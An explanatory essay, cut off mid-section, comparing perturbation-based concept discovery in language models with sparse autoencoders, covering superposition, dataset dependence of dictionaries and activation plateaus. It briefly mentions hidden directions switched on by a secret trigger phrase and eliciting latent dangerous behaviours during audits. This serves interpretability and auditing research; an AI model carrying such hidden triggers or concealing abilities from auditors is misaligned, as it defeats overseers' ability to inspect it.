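# Finding concepts in a language model by perturbing it, compared with sparse dictionary learning

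## What does it mean to find a concept by perturbing a model?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text. Engineers choose how to train it, but not which concepts it learns. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions are good. Whatever the model has learned to represent about grammar, chemistry or a speaker's mood is encoded somewhere in the calculations it does with those weights. Interpretability is the research field that tries to recover those concepts.

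Most researchers who look for concepts in a language model use dictionary learning. They record the model's internal states on a large body of text and train a small second network to break each state into a few recurring parts. Newer methods need only one or a few prompts. The researcher disturbs, or perturbs, the model's internal state while it processes a prompt, lets the computation continue, and infers from the model's reaction which concepts it has. The idea is that a model should react strongly when a perturbation changes a quantity it uses, and weakly otherwise.

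### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and token position.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer of a transformer as reading from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adding its output to that vector. At any depth, the residual stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers move information from one token position to another, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately through a large set of simple units called neurons. The residual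 stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

What a layer writes into the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it, so a change at layer 2 can still matter at layer 40. The individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole stream, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If the residual stream represents concepts, a researcher is therefore unlikely to find them by inspecting single coordinates and has to look along other directions.

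### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) break it into two claims, that a model combines concepts by adding their vectors and that the length of a concept's vector gives the concept's intensity. They distinguish a strong version, in which every concept works this way, from a weak version, in which some do. Experiments have refuted the strong version for certain models. Much evidence supports the weak version, and both dictionary learning and most perturbation work rely on it.

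The simplest way to get such a direction is to subtract. Take pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", record the activation for each prompt at some layer, and subtract the average over the "she" prompts from the average over the "he" prompts:

$$\mathbf{d} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{he}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{she}}$$

The bars stand for averages. Whatever the two prompts in a pair share (running, home, the past tense) largely cancels, leaving gender and anything else that differs consistently across the pairs. Dividing $\mathbf{d}$ by its length gives a contrastive direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) built directions this way from at least 30 pairs per concept, for languages, programming languages, sentiment, verb tense and several other contrasts.

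A researcher can also add such a vector to the model's activations to change what the model does, in which case it is called a steering vector. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did this in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Starting from a neutral input, they pushed the activation toward the poor end of a wealth direction, and the model's continuations turned to poverty. Pushing along the gender direction produced feminine-coded text, and pushing along a combination of the two produced text that was both feminine-coded and about poverty. This is roughly what one would expect if concepts add. The researchers caution, however, that an interpretable change in the text does not establish that the direction is a unit of the model's own computation.

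### Superposition

A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for at most 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed in very small networks how a model can store more features than it has dimensions, by using directions that overlap somewhat. This is called superposition, and it relies on few features being present at once.

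For example, a network can represent three features in two dimensions. When the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is three arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other, with their tips forming an equilateral triangle. If the arrows stand for French, poetry and sport, a text in French that has nothing to do with poetry or sport produces an activation equal to the French arrow. To read the features back, the network projects the activation onto each arrow, which gives 1 for French and −½ for each of the others. The two wrong readings are called interference. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, corrects them, leaving 1 for French and 0 for poetry and sport.

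A French poem is harder to represent because its two arrows add up to a vector that gives ½ for French, ½ for poetry and −1 for sport. After the ReLU, the network has the right features at half strength. If the French poem is about football, the three arrows cancel completely. The arrangement therefore works well only if these features rarely occur together. In high dimensions, many more features can be stored with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

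*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition in which features are in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each one to a stated tolerance. How wide the layer must be depends on the kind of decoder. In theoretical models, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once. Sparsity is of interest because, in these models, a decoder that searches for an explanation with few active features needs a width that grows only roughly in proportion to that number.

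Researchers dispute whether large models work this way. Superposition was proposed in part to explain why single neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, such as the fronts of cars and the faces of cats. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread this evidence, and that ordinary architectural problems and weak tools accounted for most of it. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents the neurons of language models as sparse units that a person can describe concisely. Within weeks, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied with measurements of how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty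 times as many as the smallest. Heimersheim also thinks superposition is more likely than not, because language models seem to carry out more separate computations, including the recall of facts, than they have neurons.

The disagreement is mainly about neurons inside MLP layers. Most perturbation experiments are done on the residual stream, which has no neurons and no preferred axes, so researchers still have to find the right directions there, whichever side is correct.

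### Learning a dictionary from recorded activations

The standard tool for that problem is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. A researcher runs the model over a large corpus and records the activations at one layer. A small network with two parts then learns to compress and rebuild them. The encoder $f_\theta$ turns an activation $h$, with $d$ numbers, into a longer list $z = f_\theta(h)$, with $m$ numbers, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{h} = b + Dz$, where $b$ is a constant vector and each column of the matrix $D$ is a direction in activation space. Each of the $m$ entries, with its direction and its strength on a given input, is a latent. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the usual training objective:

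$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - b - Df_\theta(h)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the recorded activations. The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and $\Omega(z)$ is a penalty on having many active latents, often the sum of their absolute values. The coefficient $\lambda$ weights the penalty relative to the error, so a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents per token and a less accurate reconstruction. Some designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input.

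The formula does not include the layers after $h$, so an SAE can score well by rebuilding the activation from few parts even if the model never uses those parts. The reconstruction is also imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. GPT-4's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

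The latents come without names. To label one, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and have another language model write a description. The website Neuronpedia hosts dictionaries with such labels. One dictionary, for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, has 131,072 latents, and the automatic label for latent 26,999 is "heavily". Lamsiyah and colleagues treat such a label as a hypothesis. It should predict when the latent will be active on unseen text, including text that resembles the concept but lacks it.

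Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are appealing because they give a researcher a catalogue of thousands of concepts without the researcher having to name any in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) found that SAE latents scored higher on an automated measure of interpretability than the directions from alternative methods. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) credits SAEs with separating features that a model has superimposed.

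### Disturbing one prompt

A perturbation experiment begins with an anchor prompt, which can be any ordinary piece of text. The researcher runs the model as far as some early layer, takes the activation $\mathbf{a}$ at one token position, alters it, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. Write $F$ for everything the model does between that layer and a later point of measurement, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. For a push of size $r$ along a unit vector $\mathbf{d}$, the response is

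$$R(\mathbf{d}, r) = \lVert F(\mathbf{a} + r\,\mathbf{d}) - F(\mathbf{a})\rVert$$

The size of the response is the distance between the later activation with the push and the same activation without it. One can also compare the model's next-token probabilities, or let the model continue writing and read the text. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim usually perturb at layer 2 and measure at the second-to-last layer, so that as much of the model as possible lies in between. They take the median over 30 anchor prompts of five tokens each, because the size of the response varies a lot between prompts.

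A perturbation can also change the model's weights. Changing the output weights of an early MLP layer amounts to adding a steering vector that varies with the input, because the change in what the layer adds to the residual stream depends on which of its neurons are active.

Testing a single direction takes two runs of the model per prompt and no training. A researcher can test a candidate chosen in advance, such as a contrastive direction, an SAE latent or a random vector for comparison. Alternatively, a computer can search for the directions that produce the largest response, as in MELBO ("mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors"). This search needs no labels, and the researcher learns what a direction represents by reading what the perturbed model writes.

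### Two meanings of "feature"

Dictionary learning and perturbation can disagree, because a pattern may be prominent in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. We can therefore distinguish features of the activations, which are patterns that help describe recorded activations whether or not the model uses them, from features of the model, which are units of representation that the model's computations use.

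Suppose an early layer encodes whether a text uses British or American spelling, but no later layer uses this information. An SAE might well learn a latent for it, since the information recurs throughout the corpus and representing it improves the reconstruction. The latent's label would look convincing too, because its strongest examples would be full of words like "colour" and "centre". But a perturbation along this direction would pass through the residual stream without changing anything else. Conversely, later layers may depend heavily on a direction that ordinary text almost never activates, such as one switched on by a secret trigger phrase. A latent for such a rare direction would barely improve the average reconstruction, so an SAE may not learn one. Perturbing the model along the direction could reveal it even on a prompt that does not contain the trigger.

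An SAE finds what is common in the data, while perturbing a model shows what the model reacts to. These will often be the same, because training rewards a model for using regularities in text. How much they differ in practice is an empirical question, and there is evidence that the latents an SAE finds depend on the corpus.

Neither definition is precise enough to settle hard cases. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input but found this too broad, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two. They preferred to call something a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it, and admitted that this was slightly circular. Mixtures are also a problem for perturbation, because a response by itself does not show that the direction is a single concept. A push along "cat plus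 car" disturbs two things the model uses, so the model will presumably respond to it as well.

### Where the approach comes from

Andrew Mack first proposed searching for concepts this way in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024). A model's behaviour depends so much on the wording of a prompt that auditors cannot be sure whether it lacks a dangerous ability or whether they have failed to find the right words. Mack suggested perturbing the model's internals instead and seeing which behaviours result. Earlier researchers had made steering vectors from a single prompt, a pair of prompts or large contrastive sets, but always for a behaviour they already had in mind.

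Mack also argues in the post that if a vector has an abnormally large effect on later activations for its size, this is evidence that later computations use it. Later work relies on this principle. When random vectors of the same size changed the output at all, the model mostly just rephrased its original answer. Mack contrasts this principle with the sparsity assumption of SAEs, which can pick out all the relevant features only with enough examples, but sees the two methods as complementary. An SAE would provide a broad catalogue of features, and perturbation would find the directions that matter on a few high-stakes prompts, including ones that come into play only in unusual situations.

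Mack was looking for behaviours, whereas Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher formerly at Apollo Research and FAR.AI, argued in 2026 for using perturbation to find the model's features themselves. His main argument is that the test is close to data-free. It needs some text to perturb, but it measures whether the model privileges a direction, regardless of how often the corresponding concept appears in a corpus. He calls the programme a shortcut because listing the features active at a given moment may be easier than working out the circuits that compute them. Having a complete and trustworthy list would be close to reading the model's mind.

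Heimersheim says that perturbation also relies on an assumption, namely that the model's feature directions are local optima of sensitivity, so tilting one slightly weakens the response. SAEs rely on the assumption that sparse combinations of features are the best compression of the activations. Neither assumption involves human concepts. He concludes that if either held across several generations of models, it would probably hold for the next, even if that model reasoned in concepts alien to people. This seems a fair argument about scaling, but it depends on the assumption being true of today's models, for which he claims only a proof of concept from the experiments with Ferreira da Silva.

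## What do dictionaries pick up from the data they are trained on?

Recorded activations depend on both the model and the text that researchers ran through it, and the SAE objective doesn't separate the two influences. Chughtai and Bushnaq concluded in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) that a dictionary learned this way will probably consist of features of the activations rather than the features of the model that researchers want. Their argument applies to every method that decomposes one layer's activations without considering how later layers use them. They base it on four examples, each showing a different way such methods fail.

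### Curves the model ignores or divides differently

Suppose a model computes some function of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve, but the model has never learned this and treats $x$ and $y$ as independent. The activations still trace out a version of the curve because they are transformed inputs, so a researcher could easily mistake it for something the model has learned. Text is full of such regularities, and a finite model can use only some of them. Explaining all the structure in the activations may therefore be harder than explaining the model.

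A dictionary can also misrepresent a curve that the model does use. Suppose a curve winds through ten dimensions of activation space. An SAE with 500 latents can approximate it closely by giving each short segment its own latent. But the model might use only 100 directions for the same curve, spaced widely along most of it and very finely along the few stretches that matter for later computation. Most of the SAE's latents would not match the model's directions, and the SAE can't learn from the activations alone which stretches matter. Chughtai and Bushnaq report a set of segment latents like this in GPT-2 small, where the curve encodes each token's position in the text.

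Such curves seem to be common. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found them in Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours. When they moved an activation along the curve from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the model uses these curves. SAEs did cover them, but with a disorganised mix of redundant latents, only some of which were specific to a short stretch. A researcher inspecting the latents one at a time would rarely notice that they belonged to a curve.

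### When the sparser dictionary is the wrong one

In the next example, a model represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Its later layers read colour and shape separately, so its features are the four properties blue, red, square and circle. If these properties have unit vectors at right angles to one another, a blue square has the activation $\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{s}$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$.

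A dictionary that matches the model has one latent per property, and every object needs two of them, each at strength 1. A rival dictionary has one latent per object, such as $(\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{s})/\sqrt{2}$ for the blue square. Every object then needs a single latent, at strength $\sqrt{2}$. Both dictionaries have four entries and both rebuild every activation perfectly, so the loss differs only in the sparsity penalty. With the usual penalty on the sum of the strengths, it is

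$$\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda \quad\text{for properties}, \qquad \lambda\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\lambda \quad\text{for objects.}$$

The wrong dictionary has the lower loss for every positive $\lambda$, so adjusting $\lambda$ does not help. If the penalty counts active latents instead, the correct dictionary's penalty is twice as large as the wrong one's. If the penalty is dropped and exactly two latents are allowed to be active, the two dictionaries have equal loss.

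What a dictionary picks up also depends on its size. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 latents are enough for the properties, while the objects need 100. A small dictionary may therefore have to represent the properties, while a larger one has room for a latent for each combination. Something similar happens in practice. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) trained SAEs of three sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet. A single San Francisco latent in the SAE with one million latents split into two in the SAE with four million and eleven in the one with 34 million. The finer latents are not necessarily wrong, but their level of detail depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

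Feature absorption is a related fault that occurs when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". According to *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, the sparsity penalty encourages one latent for "pig" and another for "mammal except pig", because only one of them then has to be active for each mammal. The resulting latents can miss arbitrary cases. For example, a latent that seems to represent words beginning with S might be active on only 95% of them.

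Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, studied this first-letter task in 36 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they took the narrowest latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of these latents came close to matching the letter. Most were broader, and the one for B also covered "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues doubt that a hierarchy is always the cause. The latents that were active on the missing tokens instead were mostly for particular words or stems, and about half of the tokens they covered did not begin with the letter.

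### By-products of a computation

The last example concerns a layer that has to compute $x^2$ from $x$ with ten neurons. Each neuron can only compute a hinge, a function that stays at zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line. If the hinges sit at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the weighted sum

$$x^2 \approx \text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2) + \dots + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-9)$$

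is exact at every whole number from 0 to 10. For $x = 3$, the first three neurons have the values 3, 2 and 1, the others are zero, and the sum is $3 + 4 + 2 = 9$.

The next layer uses only this sum, so only the direction $(1, 2, 2, \dots, 2)$ matters in the ten-dimensional space of neuron values. The other nine dimensions are by-products, so raising the first neuron by 2 and lowering the second by 1, for example, leaves the result unchanged. An SAE trained on the ten values has no access to the output weights, which specify the important direction, and would probably learn latents for different ranges of $x$.

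If a layer computed only one function, a researcher could read the direction off the weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore also describe a more realistic layer, in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, using ten neurons for each. Each neuron helps compute 20 functions on average, so the functions' by-products overlap. An SAE's latents might still look meaningful, because each would tend to be active on inputs for a particular task. The problem would become visible only when someone tried to work out how the latents affect the next layer.

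### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

One way to test the worry behind these thought experiments is to train SAEs on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its own state before training and with two versions whose weights they redrew at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of its token vectors.

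They trained the SAEs on 100 million tokens and sampled 100 latents from each. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described each latent, then used the description to judge which highlighted tokens had activated it. In the largest Pythia model, the scores on this task overlapped for the trained and random versions, while the noise control did little better than chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in smaller models, consistent with an earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random single-layer transformers.

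The random models produced simple latents. One was active only on the word "tasks", though its description, which listed nouns for tasks, responsibilities and jobs, suggested a broader concept. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models.

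An untrained network may yield tidy latents because language is already sparse, in that any one word or topic is absent from most text. If the input to a layer is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ has few non-zero entries, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $(WD)\mathbf{z}$, which has the same sparse $\mathbf{z}$ and a new dictionary. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation but leave the cause open. They also say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones. Their result concerns the scores, which were a large part of the evidence that the latents came from the model rather than the data.

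Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model and randomised the SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, they required each latent's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a random starting vector. The average label score was 0.88, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. This result is less damaging to SAEs than it looks, because the restriction still leaves room for learning. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to that point. When the directions could not move at all, the share of variance that the SAE explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, so learning the directions does help to rebuild the activations, even if it barely changes the label scores.

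Another reason for doubt is that the features change when training is repeated. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of 131,000 latents, only 30% of the features recurred from one run to another. Bhalla and colleagues suggest a benign explanation, that a curve can be divided into segments in many equally good ways. Even so, a list that changes this much between runs can't be treated as the definitive list of the model's features.

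### Changing the corpus

If latents reflect the data, a different corpus should produce different latents from the same model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, using Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained two SAEs on the same middle layer, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of training data. One corpus was the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other was a million conversations with chatbots. They formatted both corpora as chats and kept all other settings the same.

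Kissane and colleagues tested the dictionaries on the refusal direction, which is known to matter to the model. They computed it as the contrastive direction between harmful and harmless requests, using 64 pairs. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to approximate this direction better than a single latent from the chat dictionary did. The most important chat latent was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. One of the three most important Pile latents was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

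This was hardly visible in the general quality measures. On chat data, the Pile dictionary explained 75% of the variance and the chat dictionary explained 81%. On Pile text, the Pile dictionary did better by a similar margin.

Kissane and colleagues then trained SAEs on the base version of Qwen, which had not yet learned to behave as an assistant. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. For this concept, the choice of training text mattered more than the choice of model. The experiment used one small model and a single SAE for each combination, so its exact numbers are not very reliable. The dictionary trained on the Pile largely missed a feature that the model had. This is a different fault from the one Heap and colleagues found in random transformers, where the latents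 had no learned computation behind them.

### Why a rare or absent concept gets no latent

The training objective explains such gaps. Suppose a concept occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always with strength $a$, along a direction that no other latent helps to rebuild. Without a latent for it, the reconstruction error on those tokens is $a^2$. With one, the SAE can choose a strength $z$ that minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the best choice is $z = a - \lambda/2$. Averaged over the corpus, the latent lowers the loss by

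$$p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2,$$

provided that $a$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. The benefit is proportional to the frequency of the concept. As the dictionary has a limited number of entries, training tends to spend them on common concepts. If $p$ is zero, the benefit is zero too, and no step of training pushes any latent towards the direction, however strongly the model would react to it.

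Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data to show how the frequency of directions affects which ones an SAE recovers. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents per input recovered 99.9% of them. When the frequencies varied over four orders of magnitude, as they might in real text, the same design recovered 43%, and three other designs recovered 7–9%. In this second test, all four designs recovered almost exclusively the most common directions, yet each explained about 71% of the variance.

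*Scaling Monosemanticity* searched dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each name occurred in text like the SAEs' training data. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept if the concept occurred at least about once per N tokens, where N was the number of latents in use. A dictionary would therefore need about a billion latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

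Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether frequency in the SAE's corpus or in the model's own training data mattered, because the two datasets were very similar. The Qwen experiment helps separate these explanations because it changed the SAE's corpus while keeping the same model. Changing the corpus was enough to change the latents.

A dictionary can help detect a concept even when no single latent represents it. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on an image model's representations of ten classes of picture, then again without one class, the tench, a freshwater fish. With the tench included, a single latent detected it with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and its maximum is 1.) Without it, the best combination of latents learned from the other classes still reached 0.80. In a second type of SAE, 94% of the detections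 were correct, but they covered only 61% of the tench pictures. The tench was the easiest class to separate from the rest, so other missing concepts may be harder to detect. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues used labelled tench pictures to choose the combination, and someone who did not know to look for a tench would have found nothing in the dictionary to suggest one.

### Can better dictionaries solve the problem?

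Some researchers reply that much of this is harmless. A person can still learn from a latent for "red square" that the model represents red things and squares, even if the model represents colour and shape separately. They can work out the effect of red by combining the effects of "red square" and "red circle". It is often useful to describe a computation at a different level from the one the model uses, and a human reader may not need the model's exact units.

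But this reply would defend raw neuron values equally well. They contain everything the model represents, without reconstruction error, and one can in principle work out the rest from later layers, though the dictionary was supposed to do that. The choice of units also matters for new inputs. If later layers read colour separately, they can handle a red triangle, while a dictionary of the four original objects has no entry for one. The reply is therefore convincing if the aim is to know roughly what a model represents, but less so if the aim is to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar case.

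Better controls would also help. A researcher can scramble a model's weights while preserving more of their structure, or train the SAE on random token sequences, and then trust only measures that differ between the real case and the control. The token-spread measure of Heap and colleagues passes this kind of test. However, controls can only check a dictionary after training.

The more ambitious response is to put later computation into the training objective, and there are several ways of doing so. An end-to-end SAE learns to keep the model's final predictions the same when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. A transcoder is a wide, sparse substitute for an MLP layer, trained to produce the same output from the same input. Jacobian SAEs, which Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, come in pairs, one for the input $\mathbf{x}$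 of an MLP layer and one for its output $\mathbf{y}$. Their training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lVert\mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\lvert J_{ij}\rvert,$$

up to constant factors. Here $k$ is the number of latents active at once, and $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which output latent $i$ changes when input latent $j$ does. The last term rewards pairs of dictionaries in which each output latent depends on only a few input latents.

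With 32,000 latents on each side, $J$ has about a billion entries per token, but only those between active latents matter, which leaves 1,024 when $k = 32$. Training a pair of SAEs on a small model took 72 minutes, slightly more than twice the 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. In Pythia-410m, the pairs had far fewer strong connections than ordinary SAEs, with slightly worse reconstructions and similar label scores. The connections were also much sparser in the trained model than in a randomised copy, which suggests that the sparsity partly reflects something the model learned. So far the method works on one MLP layer at a time.

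Chughtai and Bushnaq doubt that current versions of these methods deal with all four examples, and the colour and shape example supports their doubt. An end-to-end SAE should leave out a regularity that the model doesn't use, because representing it doesn't improve the predictions. But end-to-end training can't distinguish the two dictionaries in this example, because both reconstruct the activations perfectly and so leave the predictions unchanged. The sparsity penalty therefore still favours the wrong one.

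The Jacobian penalty does not obviously help either. Suppose the layer passes colour to one output latent and shape to another. For a blue square, the property dictionary has two connections of strength 1. The object dictionary also has two, but each has strength $1/\sqrt{2}$, so its penalty is smaller. The property dictionary, which is the right one, looks simpler only when we count connections over all four objects, because it has four and the object dictionary has eight.

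### Which of these faults would perturbation avoid?

A perturbation experiment does not try to compress a corpus, so it can most clearly avoid the problem of a curve that the data follow but the model ignores. If a model treats $x$ and $y$ as independent, it will respond to a change in either in the same way whether or not the result lies on the curve. For the same reason, a concept that is rare or absent in the corpus can still produce a response, provided that the researcher has a way to find its direction.

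When 500 latents represent 100 directions, perturbation could help by showing where along the curve the model is sensitive to small changes, and so which stretches it represents finely. But if the model's real unit is the curve itself, a push along a single direction soon moves the activation off it. Bhalla and colleagues give this as a reason why steering with individual SAE latents often fails.

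Colour and shape are harder to separate, because the model will also respond to "red plus square", which is a mixture like "cat plus car". To separate them, an experiment has to show that the model responds differently to the pure colour and shape directions than to the mixture.

Researchers disagree about whether the by-products of computing $x^2$, such as latents for different ranges of $x$, are a problem in practice. Sceptics argue that these latents would at least be active when the model is computing $x^2$, and that the result itself appears in the next layer, where a transcoder might find it. They also see little sign so far that such by-products crowd out other latents. Others respond that a standard transcoder is also built from hinge functions, so it would need several latents to represent a single $x^2$.

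In the small version of the example, perturbation correctly identifies the direction as a by-product, because raising the first neuron by 2 and lowering the second by 1 has no effect. But in the crowded layer, the same two neurons also serve many other functions. The same push would disturb those functions and change the model's output, even though the direction is not a feature of any of them. This is less of a concern for experiments on the residual stream, where the layer's output weights have already reduced the ten neuron values to their weighted sum.

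## How does a model respond when one activation is nudged?

To compare directions fairly, a researcher has to perturb the activation by the same amount along each one. Adding a vector changes the activation's length as well as its direction, and two vectors of the same size can change the length by different amounts. Many experiments therefore rotate the activation instead, which keeps its length fixed.

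### Rotating an activation

A candidate direction $\mathbf{d}$ may point partly along the anchor prompt's activation $\mathbf{a}$ itself. Removing that part leaves $\mathbf{d}_\perp$, which is at right angles to $\mathbf{a}$. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then turn the activation by an angle $\alpha$ with the formula

$$\mathbf{a}(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,\mathbf{a} + \sin(\alpha)\,\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_\perp}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_\perp\rVert}.$$

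Turning the activation (10, 0) by 30° toward the second axis gives about (8.7, 5), which still has length 10. At 90° the activation has no component in its original direction, and at 180° it points the opposite way.

Measuring the model's response at many angles gives a response curve. One measure of the response is the distance between late-layer activations, called the L2 distance. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before the perturbation, $p_i$, and after it, $q_i$:

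$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

If a model gives "quiet" a probability of 0.8 and "dark" 0.2, and a perturbation changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.09. The divergence would reach 0.5 if the probability of "quiet" fell to just over 0.3.

The shape of the curve depends on the measure used. For very small perturbations, L2 distance generally grows in proportion to their size, while KL divergence grows with the square of their size. A KL curve therefore starts flat for any smooth function, whether or not the model resists the perturbation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) preferred L2 distance in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* because KL plots tended to hide the structure they were looking for.

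To reduce a curve to a single number, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim record the smallest angle at which the response exceeds a threshold. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost at once. When they measured the response by KL divergence, the most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least sensitive ones. They now set the threshold separately for each pair of directions, at half the smaller of the two maximum responses.

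### Plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran early experiments of this kind on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They used ten-token passages of web text and perturbed the last token's activation after the first layer in random directions. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle between the original and perturbed activations reached about 40°, then changed quickly. The range over which later layers hardly respond is called an activation plateau.

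This range is surprisingly wide. According to Giglemiani and colleagues, activations at this layer have a typical length of about 56, so a turn of 40° moves one by about 38. They measured a distance of about 40 between the activations of two unrelated prompts. A random push can therefore have little effect on the output even when it moves an activation almost as far as switching to an unrelated prompt would.

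Heimersheim and Mendel also applied the same random pushes to artificial starting points, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. (The covariance describes how much the activations vary along each direction.) From these points, the divergence rose immediately. The flat start therefore did not occur everywhere in activation space, and it was not just a by-product of measuring KL divergence.

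### How training and depth sharpen a plateau

A plateau ends at a boundary, which a researcher can locate by moving from one prompt's activation to another's. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ of two prompts after the first layer and replaced $\mathbf{a}$ with $\mathbf{a} + t(\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{a})$, raising $t$ from 0 to 1.

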